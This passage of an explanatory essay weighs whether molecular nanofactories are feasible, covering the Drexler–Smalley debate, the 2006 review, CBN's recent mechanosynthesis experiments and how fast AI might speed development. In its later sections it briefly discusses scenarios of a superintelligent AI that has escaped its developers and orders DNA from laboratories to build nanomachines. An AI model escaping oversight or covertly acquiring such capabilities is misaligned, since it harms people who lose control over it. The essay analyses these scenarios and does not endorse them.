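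In the last letter, Smalley accepted that a robot arm could make two molecules react, but said it would usually be the wrong reaction. He said he had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. He then accused Drexler and the people around him of having "scared our children".

Drexler and Smalley never settled how many reactions work when a machine pushes the molecules together. Drexler pointed to the huge range of things that chemists already make in solution, but this doesn't show that the same reactions would work in a machine. Smalley gave no calculation to show that they wouldn't. They also had different machines in mind, with Smalley still attacking a tiny self-copying robot while Drexler was by then defending a fixed factory.

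Smalley was at least partly wrong about water. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) points out that the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis doesn't operate in a watery environment, and that engineers had modified proteins to work well outside the conditions of a cell. But people who know the experiments better than either man did still support his point about the short list. Moriarty (2005), a surface physicist at the University of Nottingham, wrote in *Nanotechnology* that computer-controlled chemistry with single molecules was a "demonstrably valid" idea. He thought *Nanosystems* lacked the detailed chemistry of each step, which he compared to a computer's machine language. He expected mechanosynthesis to work only for a narrow set of materials, and considered the claim that it could make virtually anything fundamentally flawed. In 2005, nobody had done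 the simplest reaction in *Nanosystems*, pulling off a single hydrogen atom mechanically, though experiments in 2025 and 2026 bear on how short the list is.

A short list of reactions might be enough to build a great deal. Ribosomes make every protein in nature by repeating essentially one bond-forming reaction to link about twenty kinds of amino acid. But the finished chain usually has to fold in water before it works, so the ribosome also illustrates the dependence on water that worried Smalley.

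### The 2006 review

Drexler asked for an independent scientific review in both his letters. Two days after *Chemical & Engineering News* published them, a new federal law required one on a narrower question, whether molecular self-assembly was feasible for manufacturing. In self-assembly, molecules in a fluid drift together into an ordered structure without anything to guide them. The National Research Council held a workshop of experts in February 2005, and its committee decided to also consider machines that build complex systems with molecular precision.

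The committee found that self-assembly works for materials and fairly simple devices, but becomes unreliable as the number of parts grows because it cannot correct mistakes. If each step goes wrong with probability p, the chance that n steps all go right is about e^(−pn). With an error rate of one in a million, about 37 per cent of products that take a million steps would be perfect, but practically none that take a billion. A factory can avoid this problem by discarding bad parts at each stage and guiding good ones into place, which is roughly what Drexler proposed.

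The committee accepted that Drexler's arguments about molecular machines use established science, and that theorists can calculate how fast, accurate and efficient the machines might be. But it concluded that nobody could reliably predict what engineers would eventually achieve on any of these measures, or which line of research would get them there. Researchers can show with a computer model that a structure would be stable and still not know how to build it. The committee compared this kind of work to Tsiolkovsky's paper on rockets and to studies of space elevators. The comparison illustrates the selection problem, because rockets now fly every week and nobody has built a space elevator.

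The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, presented the review as a call for experiments. The committee did want funding to go to researchers who could test the models in the laboratory. But it found the ideas hard to evaluate without such tests, so it neither endorsed nor refuted them.

Richard Jones, a physicist who favours machines modelled on living cells, reached a similar judgement. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, he wrote that Drexler's proposals "do not obviously break physical laws" and that *Nanosystems* has no obvious errors that would quickly invalidate it. But he found that many vital components were still "black boxes", with a function but no worked-out design. He also thought the book's supporters underestimated both the strong forces that make small surfaces stick together and Brownian motion, the constant jostling of small objects by the molecules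 around them. He expected these to cause more trouble for machines working in ordinary surroundings than for those in a very cold vacuum.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *the hard limits of hard nanotech* replied that scanning microscopes have positioned their tips with atomic precision at room temperature for decades. This is good evidence that heat doesn't make precise positioning impossible, but weaker evidence about a whole nanofactory, because a microscope's tip sits on a large, rigid instrument, while a nanofactory's frame, arm and motor would all be small enough to shake. To the objection that parts would stick, Freitas and Merkle reply that designers have known of the problem since at least 1959 and have modelled individual parts to see which would still move. That answers the objection for the parts they modelled, but not for the black boxes, which have no parts to model.

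### What living cells prove

Yudkowsky and Soares start from molecular machines that already exist. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* describes algae as solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide. Many strains double their numbers in 10 to 20 hours, and a recently developed one doubles in just over two hours. Their ribosomes will make almost any protein given the right instructions. Some proteins have moving parts. Kinesin hauls cargo along fibres inside nerve cells at up to 200 steps a second, and ATP synthase, which makes the cell's fuel, contains a rotor that spins as protons flow through it. Proteins can also build things that aren't made of protein, such as bone.

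This refutes some early critics of nanotechnology, who thought that heat or quantum uncertainty would make any molecular machine impossible. It also shows that something microscopic can copy itself using sunlight and simple raw materials. An argument about AI that relies only on these facts doesn't have to assume that diamond machinery is possible.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that something far more powerful than algae is possible because evolution is a poor designer and has left most of the possible designs untried. Evolution can't plan ahead, so it has trouble with improvements that need several changes at once. If a useful mechanism needs five genes and each is present in a tenth of the population, only one organism in 100,000 will have all five. A giraffe's laryngeal nerve runs down its neck and back up because the route was direct in fish and evolution never rerouted it.

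Evolution is also slow. Yudkowsky and Soares use a formula in which a mutation with an advantage s takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread through a population of N. A mutation with a 3 per cent advantage would take 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. They give 2,763 generations for a population of a million, but their formula gives 921 (2,763 would be right for a 1 per cent advantage). The mistake doesn't affect their point, since even 768 generations is a long time for one improvement to spread.

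They support this with examples of machines that already outdo nature. Aircraft can carry ten thousand times as much as the strongest birds, at more than ten times the speed. They also cite a 1998 design by Freitas for an artificial red blood cell, a tiny diamond or sapphire-like pressure tank that would in theory deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells. They concede that his exact design might not work, but argue that some other design probably would.

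Evolution has certainly missed good designs. But when nature lacks a material or machine, either evolution may have been unable to find it, or the chemistry may not work under the conditions in which living things have to make it. Only the first reason suggests that a cleverer designer could easily do better. The absence of diamond in living things is a good test of which reason applies.

### From wet machines to dry ones

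Yudkowsky has suggested that enzymes for making diamond may be physically possible but hard for evolution to find, perhaps because three things would have to go right at once. The blogger bhauth disputes this in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*. Enzymes do join carbon atoms together, but they rely on other chemical groups nearby to stabilise the half-finished product. Inside a diamond, each carbon atom is bonded to four others. Attaching the fourth is especially hard, because the three existing bonds leave no room for the temporary double bond that many carbon-joining reactions use. Building diamond needs highly reactive fragments that an enzyme can't stabilise. One commenter doubted this argument because cells join carbon atoms whenever they make fat, but came to think that making diamond with enzymes would be very hard, though perhaps not impossible.

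On this point bhauth has the better argument. Animals have bones of calcium phosphate because its ingredients dissolve in water and proteins can carry them. That explains the lack of diamond skeletons better than the idea that evolution searches poorly. The objection is weaker against *Nanosystems*, where machines would handle the reactive fragments in an environment containing nothing else that the fragments could react with. But bhauth also argues that producing such fragments takes extreme conditions that only large equipment can contain. Drexler proposed preparing them inside the factory, so if bhauth is right about this too, Drexler's design would need large equipment to supply it.

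They also disagree about strength. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that proteins hold their shape mainly through forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. bhauth argues that Yudkowsky confuses the strength of molecules with that of large objects, which depends on how the material is put together. Large diamonds, bhauth says, are not necessarily stronger for their weight than strong wood. A commenter replied that a machine able to control a material's fine structure could bring the material close to its theoretical strength, as spiders do with silk.

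For a molecular machine, stiffness probably matters more than strength. Diamond is a few hundred times as stiff as typical protein, so heat would move a diamond tool out of position by roughly a fifteenth to a twentieth as much as a protein tool of the same shape. Strong bonds might have other benefits. A commenter on *why yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents* argued that a protein-like molecule held together entirely by strong bonds should keep working over a wider range of temperatures and in many more liquids. These are good reasons to want stiff machinery, but the existence of cells isn't evidence that anyone can make it.

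Cells also don't prove that a general-purpose machine is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that ribosomes are general-purpose only in making proteins, but still write that machines like Drexler's could copy themselves from sunlight and air. The factory in *Nanosystems* is stationary and is fed a prepared solution, so a free-floating version would also have to collect its own carbon, make its own chemicals and carry its own power supply. Algae do all of this in water, with proteins, but nobody has shown on paper that a dry machine could do it with the parts Drexler analysed.

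The missing step is from wet machines to dry ones. Yudkowsky and Soares expect ribosomes to make proteins that act as tools, which would then make smaller, stiffer tools. Drexler had planned a similar route in *Nanosystems*, working backwards from the diamond factory to simpler machines that operate in a liquid, and from those to molecular blocks that assemble themselves. Jones objects that nobody has explained how to get from the soft machines to the hard ones. Freitas and Merkle would avoid this step by building diamond structures directly with scanning microscopes. Their method starts with the right material, but the instrument is about a million times wider than the machine it has to build and adds only a few atoms at a time.

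## What laboratories have built so far

Researchers tried Freitas and Merkle's plan to build diamond directly with scanning microscopes in the laboratory, but it failed. Years later, a closely related method worked on silicon with a new kind of microscope, though only for structures of a few atoms.

Physicists had been moving single atoms since 1990, when Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM pushed xenon atoms into position on a nickel surface at 4 kelvin (about −269°C). Xenon hardly reacts with anything, so they arranged the atoms without bonding them. Later experimenters made chemical bonds, but usually not by mechanical force. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *Annotated Bibliography on Diamond Mechanosynthesis* notes that Ho and Lee's reaction of 1999 depended on electrons from the microscope's tip. So did an experiment a year later in which Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues joined two rings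 of carbon atoms on copper. In 2006, Anne-Sophie Duwez and colleagues used mechanical force to deliver single polymer molecules to a silicon surface at room temperature. Each molecule bonded to the surface and broke away from the tip as the tip withdrew. This was a simple kind of mechanosynthesis, but it offered no obvious way to add more pieces to the first.

### The attempt on diamond

Freitas and Merkle started what became the Nanofactory Collaboration in the autumn of 2000, while both were at Zyvex. The group's *What is a Nanofactory?* lists four abilities it needed: making diamond parts by mechanosynthesis, assembling the parts, running millions of assembly lines at once, and designing and simulating the machinery. By 2010 the group had 25 participants at 13 institutions. It planned prototypes, programmable assembly and parallel assembly by 2023, and commercial nanofactories by 2030.

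That timetable assumed ideal funding, which the Collaboration put at $1 million to $5 million a year. Participants actually contributed time and equipment worth about $200,000 a year until 2007 and $800,000 a year from 2008 to 2010. The missed dates are therefore weak evidence that the chemistry is infeasible.

Nearly all the participants were theorists. They simulated a tool that would hold a pair of carbon atoms, press the pair onto a diamond surface and pull away. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, compares this to laying a brick by glueing your hand to it, glueing the brick to the wall and ripping your hand away. The method works only if the bond between the tool and the carbon breaks. In an early simulation, a tool that held the carbon with germanium atoms failed to deposit the pair four times out of five, and a silicon version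 failed every time. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time. titotal found this hard to believe, because the carbon would have had lower energy if it had stayed on the tool.

Philip Moriarty, the Nottingham physicist who had doubted that mechanosynthesis could make more than a narrow set of materials, led the only experimental team. The Nanofactory Collaboration (2008) announced that a British research council had given him £1.53 million over five years to test the collaboration's predictions, with one postdoctoral researcher and four PhD students. He told titotal that after ten months of work on diamond, his team had "no more than a few, poorly resolved" images of the surface.

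Moriarty's main difficulty was keeping the microscope's tip in working condition. Touching a surface can disrupt the arrangement of atoms at the end of the tip. On silicon, he could restore it with a voltage pulse or by pushing the tip into the surface, which coats the end with fresh silicon. Diamond is too hard for this, so each time he had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Good diamond surfaces were also difficult to prepare, whereas a silicon crystal only needs heating to about 1,200°C to form large flat areas. The group switched to silicon and got a tiny mechanical switch to work, but it never placed a carbon atom on diamond, so the theorists' tools remained untested.

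By September 2023, titotal found barely any mention of diamond mechanosynthesis after 2013 and called the research "fairly dead". titotal guessed that at the current rate, nanofactories would take at least 60 years, if they ever came, but said the field might revive if somebody found a reliable way to image the surface.

### Turning the microscope round

The revival had already begun. That same year, Freitas and Merkle were among the inventors on a patent for mechanosynthesis tools, along with chemists who later published with them at CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company. The Canadian Bank Note Company and the Canadian government fund its work. The company's first paper on its new microscope has 60 authors, so its effort is much larger than Moriarty's.

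CBN started with the tools, which are molecules that stand on a silicon surface and, once activated, hold out a single carbon atom with two hydrogens. One of its researchers announced them in August 2025 in a Somewhereville post, *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025). Four months later, *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) explained how to use such molecules.

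An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope holds a sharp tip just above a surface and applies a voltage. Electrons cross the gap, producing a current that depends so strongly on distance that the microscope can map individual atoms. But nobody can be sure how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, which is a serious problem if the tip must also carry out a precise reaction.

CBN swapped the roles of the probe and the surface. Its moving probe is a silicon pyramid whose end has a flat, clean terrace tens of nanometres across. The probe faces a silicon surface with tall molecules thinly scattered over it. When the probe passes over one of them, the molecule acts as the sharp tip, and the microscope records an image of the probe. The end of the probe is the workpiece, and the molecules both image it and carry out the reactions. The researchers know the molecules' structure exactly because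 they are made by ordinary chemical synthesis.

Heating the probe at 1,200°C for five minutes gives it a clean end, and the team can repeat this at least a dozen times. An earlier method, which shaped the silicon tip inside the microscope, took from a few hours to a month to produce a usable one. Moriarty had struggled with much the same problem.

Each tool molecule has a rigid cage of carbon atoms, the smallest unit of the diamond structure, with one germanium atom in place of a carbon. Three legs fix the cage to the surface. A pair of carbon atoms sticks up from the germanium, and an iodine atom caps the pair to stop it reacting too early. To remove a hydrogen atom from the probe, the researchers:

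1. use the molecule to image the probe and choose a hydrogen atom;
2. raise the voltage until the iodine comes off, which leaves the end of the carbon pair highly reactive;
3. line up the carbon with the chosen atom and set the voltage to zero;
4. bring the two together, pull them apart and take another image;
5. repeat the approach, going 0.05 nanometres deeper each time, until something changes;
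6. move to a fresh molecule and use it to check the result.

The team calculated that an energy barrier stops the hydrogen from moving while the surfaces are far apart and disappears as they come together. Mechanical motion therefore starts the reaction, even at the experiment's temperature of 4.4 kelvin. The reaction succeeded in 27 of 28 trials, but with so few trials, the long-run success rate could be anywhere from about 82 to 99 per cent.

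### Adding carbon and removing silicon

In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* that they could also add atoms. They covered the probe's silicon with hydrogen, then used voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms, leaving two reactive silicon atoms on opposite sides of a narrow trough. They set the voltage to zero and brought up a tool carrying a pair of carbon atoms. The pair bonded to one of the silicon atoms, and its bond to the tool's germanium broke as the tool withdrew. According to their simulations, the loose end of the pair then swung over and bonded to the other silicon atom.

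They could repeat this wherever they had prepared a site. Their largest pattern is an X of nine carbon pairs, or 18 atoms. By pressing another tool against a pair already in place, they also joined carbon to carbon and made a chain of four, the longest so far. Two such chains side by side took four steps:

| Step | Successes | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place the first carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
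| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extend one pair to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Extend the other pair to four | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

The team identified these products by comparing microscope images with simulated ones and ruling out alternatives. This is good evidence for the carbon pair, which CBN's researchers had also made on bare silicon by a different method. The evidence for the four-carbon chain is a little weaker, because nobody had reported that structure before and one feature of the simulated image doesn't appear in the real one. Cowie and colleagues attribute the missing feature to the microscope's limited resolution.

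In nine of the 351 attempts, the tool removed a nearby hydrogen atom instead of delivering its carbon. During the last step, the team also saw the same wrong product more than once. They suspect that either the tool or the new chain bonded to the neighbouring finished chain. If so, crowding may explain why the last step has the lowest success rate, although with only 32 attempts the difference could be due to chance.

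Placement works better than theory alone would have predicted. For placement to work, the carbon–germanium bond has to break while the carbon–silicon bond holds, but calculations put their strengths within about 1 per cent of each other, with the germanium bond slightly stronger.

The same tool was much less reliable on bare silicon. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found that it delivered its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. They then made a second tool to remove silicon atoms deliberately, by shortening the legs and replacing the germanium with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly. This tool removed a silicon atom in 63 of 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and 100 of 100 at 77 kelvin, a temperature that cheap liquid nitrogen can provide. A hundred successes in a row are still compatible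 with a failure rate of up to about 3 per cent.

The team used the new tool to remove about ten silicon atoms in sequence, carving an L shape. With the old tool, they had seldom been able to work toward a planned arrangement for more than about five steps. They also corrected a mistake for the first time. When one operation left a stray silicon atom on the surface, they saw it in the image and picked it up with another tool.

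This paper's authors have all worked for CBN, which has filed patents and keeps the underlying data private, so other laboratories may find the work hard to repeat.

### What this means for the sceptics

Smalley's "fat fingers" objection fails for these reactions because a single tool approaches the chosen atom and the silicon crystal holds the neighbouring atoms in place. The "sticky fingers" problem was real but had a practical solution, since whether the tool released its carbon depended on the surface, and changing the tool changed which reaction took place. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, written for supporters of cryonics who hope that nanomachines will repair frozen bodies, concludes that in these limited systems the two objections are "design problems rather than fundamental prohibitions". Its readers have an interest in that conclusion, but the experiments support it.

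Smalley's later objection, that only a very short list of reactions would work reliably, has not been refuted. CBN can carry out four reactions, all in a vacuum and at very low temperatures: removing hydrogen from silicon, removing silicon from silicon, attaching a carbon pair to silicon, and attaching a carbon pair to another carbon pair. By comparison, Freitas and Merkle calculated in 2007 that making diamond, graphene and the tools themselves would take 65 reaction sequences and nine kinds of tool.

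titotal's "fairly dead" is out of date, though titotal was right about what might bring the field back. CBN found a better way to image the workpiece, and it used silicon, which titotal had suggested might have given the Collaboration something useful. The guess of at least 60 years explicitly assumed the pace of research in 2023. Research is faster now, but three papers about structures of a few atoms are not enough to calculate a new date.

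The Nanofactory Collaboration's list of unsolved problems is a fairer test than either man's prediction, because Freitas and Merkle drew it up years before these results. *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories* includes removing hydrogen by force alone, placing a carbon pair, and carrying out two or more reactions at the same spot, preferably on diamond. CBN has done all three on silicon. The list also includes a tool that adds hydrogen, a substantial three-dimensional structure and many tools working in parallel, none of which appears in CBN's three papers. Nobody has reported carrying out the carbon steps on diamond, the material the plan was about.

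### How far there is to go

Multiplying the four success rates in the table gives about a 70 per cent chance that an attempt produces the complete eight-carbon pattern. The chance of success falls quickly as steps are added. If each step succeeds 93 per cent of the time, a ten-step sequence succeeds 48 per cent of the time, and a 100-step sequence 0.07 per cent. An even chance of completing a million steps would require a failure rate of about 7 in 10 million per step.

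A factory that threw away bad parts, roughly as Drexler proposed, could tolerate some errors. If each step succeeded 93 per cent of the time, the factory would need to make about 1,400 parts of 100 steps each to get one good one. At 99.9 per cent, nine parts in ten would be good. That success rate is a much more modest goal than 7 failures in 10 million, although the factory would also need a reliable way to test the parts and join them.

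The other option is to repair errors. If 7 per cent of steps went wrong, inspection and repair would have to fix all but about one failure in 100,000 to give a million-step product an even chance of being free of errors. CBN's microscope can already inspect every step, but picking up a loose silicon atom is an easy repair. Replacing a hydrogen atom that a tool pulled off by mistake would be harder, as would removing misplaced carbon without damaging what is underneath.

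The tools also need reloading. Each tool molecule delivers one pair of carbon atoms, and then the operator moves on to another. This is fine for 18 atoms, but the minimal self-copying machine in Freitas's study of runaway replication had about 70 million. At two atoms a step, building it would use up 35 million tool molecules. The Collaboration's calculations include reactions for reloading tools, but CBN's papers don't demonstrate any.

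CBN has not built far upwards either. Moriarty told titotal in 2023 that nobody had assembled "even a rudimentary 3D structure" with a scanning probe. The four-carbon chain is a small step towards one, but both its ends are attached to the silicon. A gear or a bearing would need branches, rings and several layers, and would eventually have to come off the surface. According to Biostasis, CBN's conference abstracts describe work on carbon pairs that carry hydrogen. Some of these pairs have two different ends, so the tool would have to control their orientation as well as their position.

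One instrument performing one step a second without a break would need more than a year for 35 million steps. CBN is much slower than that, since it takes a new image after every approach. Automation should help. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have built an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules.

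Building anything large enough to hold would take huge numbers of tools, even if each one worked very fast. A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵ carbon atoms. At the million reactions a second that Drexler hoped for, making it in an hour, one atom at a time, would take about 14 million billion tools working at once. CBN's method currently limits how closely tools can be packed, because the molecules have to be far enough apart that their images don't overlap. Crowding was also a problem in the Collaboration's simulations, which found that two of its carbon-placing tools would fuse into one useless lump if they touched end to end.

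An assembler that copied itself would have to make its own tools, frame, motors and controls. At CBN, chemists make the tool molecules in glassware, others etch the probes from silicon wafers, and the reactions happen in a vacuum chamber cooled by liquid helium. The apparatus hasn't made any part of itself. This work therefore provides no experimental support yet for the exponential growth that makes nanotechnology important to arguments about AI.

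### Proteins and DNA

titotal considered DNA the most promising material for nanotechnology because living cells already copy themselves and run enormous numbers of molecular machines in parallel. In a discussion below the review, titotal gave no more than a 10 per cent chance that a self-copying diamond factory is possible even in principle. If any material is allowed, titotal was more than 95 per cent confident that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria is possible, but had no idea how much more impressive.

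In DNA origami, researchers design short strands of DNA that fold a long one into a chosen shape. They have made cubes, spheres and flasks this way, and one team used a DNA device to target tumours in mice. A single test tube can fold vast numbers of copies at once, whereas CBN works on one site at a time, but some copies misfold and folding is slow. Brevix's *MNT Weekly Delta* (2026), an anonymous digest from June, lists new design rules from the University of Texas at Austin for folding DNA faster and with higher yields. It also lists a computational framework for designing DNA structures about a micrometre across, roughly the size of a bacterium.

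Protein designers are closer to selling products. The same digest reports that a new company, Skape Bio, will commercialise small designed proteins that act on a large family of receptors on the surface of cells. These proteins could make useful medicines, and they show that researchers can design a protein to fit a chosen target. A molecular factory would have to carry out a long series of reactions in a programmed order, which is much harder.

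A result from November 2025 is closer to manufacturing. According to the digest, the Kathan laboratory developed a molecular motor that directs the synthesis of a rotaxane, a molecule in which a ring is threaded onto an axle. The motor is an artificial machine that helps make another molecule with mechanically linked parts, but it makes only one kind of product and cannot be programmed to make others.

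None of these systems copies itself from simple raw materials. Laboratories supply the DNA strands, and living cells or chemists make the proteins. These systems also don't yet help with the stiff, dry machinery that Drexler described. titotal doubted that a flexible biological machine would hold a reactive tool any better than a computer-controlled microscope does, and asked how it would stop two tools from sticking together. Engineers who used biology to make machines in large numbers would still have to solve the chemistry that CBN is working out a few atoms at a time.

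## Whether AI could shorten decades of development to years

At the current pace of research, getting from CBN's rows of carbon atoms to a molecular factory would probably take decades, if anyone managed it at all. Cotra expects AI to get there in a year or two. Whether that is realistic depends on how researchers would spend those decades. Some of the time would go to design, calculation and interpreting results, and the rest to running experiments, building equipment and waiting. AI could make the thinking far faster, but waiting for a crystal to grow would take as long as it does now.

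Suppose a project would take people 30 years, with 60 per cent of the time going on thinking and 40 per cent on experiments, including construction and waiting. If thinking becomes a times faster and experiments become b times faster, the project takes

T = 18/a + 12/b

years. If thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, the 18 years of thinking shrink to less than a week, but the project still takes 12 years. Speeding up thought by another factor of ten saves six more days. If experiments also run five times faster, the project takes about 2.4 years.

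The 60:40 split is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. The table shows how long the same project would take if thinking were 1,000 times faster.

| Share of time spent on experiments | Experiments at today's speed | 5 times faster | 20 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 years | 7.5 months | 2 months |
| 40% | 12 years | 2.4 years | 7 months |
| 70% | 21 years | 4.2 years | 13 months |

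The forum essay estimated that superhuman AI would make 500 years of progress in about five years, assuming that everything would go 100 times faster. If experiments took up 40 per cent of those 500 years and ran no faster than now, the same AI would need 203 years.

People who agree that AI will think extremely fast can still disagree by a factor of ten or more about how long development will take, and nearly all of that disagreement is about experiments. The formula also treats thinking and experimenting as separate activities. People who expect very fast progress reject this because they believe enough thought can replace many of the experiments.

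### Thinking instead of testing

Yudkowsky and Soares make this case most directly in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, where they expect machine superintelligences to think at least 10,000 times faster than people. At that speed, a two-week experiment would seem to last nearly 400 years, so a superintelligence would have strong reason to look for a way to avoid the wait.

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that an AI would sometimes have to wait. The supplement compares research to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour.

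One argument is that a more intelligent AI could shorten research in several ways. It may notice that old observations already contain the answer, or find a quicker test that is just as reliable. It could run many quick, unreliable tests at once and combine the results. It could also skip the test by building a device that would work whichever of its ten best guesses turned out to be right. The most ambitious suggestion is to build something that does the experiments, such as a bacterium that takes instructions by radio and responds much faster than laboratory staff could. That would remove a lot of waiting, but developing the bacterium would itself require experiments.

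The historical examples give only partial support. The Human Genome Project took 13 years instead of the planned 15, and its scientists mapped most of the genome in the last two, after improving their methods. This shows that people can speed up a slow step once they concentrate on it, but also that the improvement may come late.

Einstein's theory of general relativity is a better example. Yudkowsky and Soares say that astronomers took eight years to test it, during the solar eclipse of 1919, and that the wait held up no real progress because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. (Einstein finished the theory in 1915, so the wait was eight years only if counted from 1911, when he first calculated how much the Sun bends starlight.) His 1911 figure was half the correct value, and he corrected it by thinking, before anyone had measured the effect. But he could check his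 theory against Mercury's orbit only because astronomers had tracked the planet carefully for generations. Thinking can get more out of existing data than people usually do, but there isn't much data on molecular machines.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point to space probes. Engineers can't easily repair a probe after launch, so they think much harder before building one than a software company does before releasing a program. This shows that people can substitute thought for trial and error when they have to. But a probe consists largely of parts that engineers have already tested on the ground, and nobody has a stock of tested parts for a nanofactory.

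### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use growth rates to reach a similar conclusion, that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They measure AI's research effort by the number of human researchers it would take to match it. When they wrote, in March 2025, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together these trends would let the population of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match the whole human research effort within two decades. From then on, total research effort would grow at something like AI's rate.

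Their model assumes that doubling research effort less than doubles progress, because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and people who work on the same problem at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. A century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold, or nearly double every year. Even in their conservative scenario, in which the computing power used to train models stops growing and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, AI research effort grows fivefold a year. That is about ten-million-fold over ten years, which in their model produces more than 300 years of progress.

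MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments and equipment would slow things down. They allow for this by supposing that a century of progress needs ten times more growth in research effort, raising a rounded figure of 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. Even their conservative scenario easily passes that. (At this point the paper gives the conservative growth as ten billion-fold, but fivefold growth for ten years makes ten million.)

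The factor of ten is the weak point, because it assumes that extra thought can make up for a lack of experiments at a rate of ten to one. If a project needs a particular measurement that takes at least a year, a million times more thought won't help. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that with so much thought available, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. AI could also direct people to run more experiments in parallel, and later use robots to run them. This is a good reason to expect experiments to become more productive, but it doesn't establish whether they would become twice as productive or a hundred times.

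Faster progress overall also does not guarantee faster progress towards a particular machine. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the world could make a century's progress in a decade even if medicine and high-energy physics stood still, provided that mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation moved fast enough. That makes their conclusion more likely to be true, but less useful for predicting nanotechnology, which might be one of the fields that lag. If nanotechnology did keep up with the average, the 60 to 240 years implied by Robin Hanson's guess would shrink to between 6 and 24 years, which is still several times slower than Cotra expects.

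### Why the first design would probably fail

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that emails a few DNA sequences to a laboratory and soon has a working nanofactory. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, a forum post written in reply, argues that no amount of intelligence could design a new kind of self-copying machine from what people know now and have it work the first time. The AI would need skilled laboratories to run precise experiments, build prototypes and report in detail how they failed. An experienced engineer can design a complicated circuit board that works at the first attempt, but only because each chip behaves predictably when used as its maker specifies, and nobody has components like that for nanomachines.

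An AI might try to avoid this by simulating everything. Quantum mechanics describes atoms extremely accurately, but solving its equations exactly for more than a few particles takes an impossible amount of computing, so chemists use approximations. titotal, who simulates nanoscale materials professionally, notes that high-quality calculations can take days or weeks even on a supercomputer. Small errors can also matter. Calculated bond strengths alone suggested that CBN's tool would keep its carbon, but the tool usually released it.

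A commenter on titotal's review replied that weeks of computing are not very long for a patient AI. Human-level AI could also put almost unlimited work into better approximations to speed up the calculations. But an AI that had escaped from its developers might not have a supercomputer. Another commenter pointed out that it might need nanotechnology to build the computers it would use to invent nanotechnology.

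Yudkowsky replied that in 2008, people told him even a superintelligence couldn't work out what shape a protein would fold into, which he had considered the hardest step on the route to nanotechnology. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 later predicted the shapes of most natural proteins, though it was nowhere near superintelligent. He concluded that arguments of this kind have a poor record. The example is a reason not to treat a problem as permanently unsolvable just because the exact calculation is too long.

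But AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out since the 1970s, rather than deducing them from physics. CBN's 351 attempts at placing carbon are probably the best record of their kind, but they are far too few to train a similar model. AlphaFold is therefore better evidence for the first stage of Yudkowsky's route, which uses designed proteins, than for the later stages, which use stiff materials for which nobody has collected such data.

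Other replies to the forum post suggest that an AI could manage with less data. It would need computationally intensive simulations only for a design's basic parts, and could then treat each part as a unit with known behaviour, as circuit designers do with transistors. It could also leave wide margins for error, as engineers do with bridges. One commenter supported this with a passage from Drexler's *Radical Abundance*, which explains that engineers find the strength of a particular grade of steel by stretching a sample until it breaks, rather than by calculating it, and then use the measured figure to design bridges and cars. Engineers can therefore design a lot with limited knowledge, but in this example they still need a physical test.

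There is a convincing argument that AI would not get an exotic technology right the first time, but it doesn't prove that the delay would be long. If a machine has 100 new parts, each with a 95 per cent chance of working as designed, the chance that they all work at the first attempt is 0.6 per cent. If the designer can see which parts failed and redesign them with the same 95 per cent chance of success, the chance that everything works rises to 78 per cent by the second round and 99 per cent by the third. Real failures are seldom so easy to trace, but a designer who is usually right still needs only a few rounds, far fewer than one who is usually wrong. The delay also depends on how long each round takes. Fifty rounds take a little over four years at a month each, but only seven weeks at a day each.

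### What intelligence can't hurry

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a former biologist, pays more attention to laboratory work than most forecasters do. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He lists five things that would hold it back: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, problems too complex or chaotic to predict, limits that people and their laws impose, and the laws of physics.

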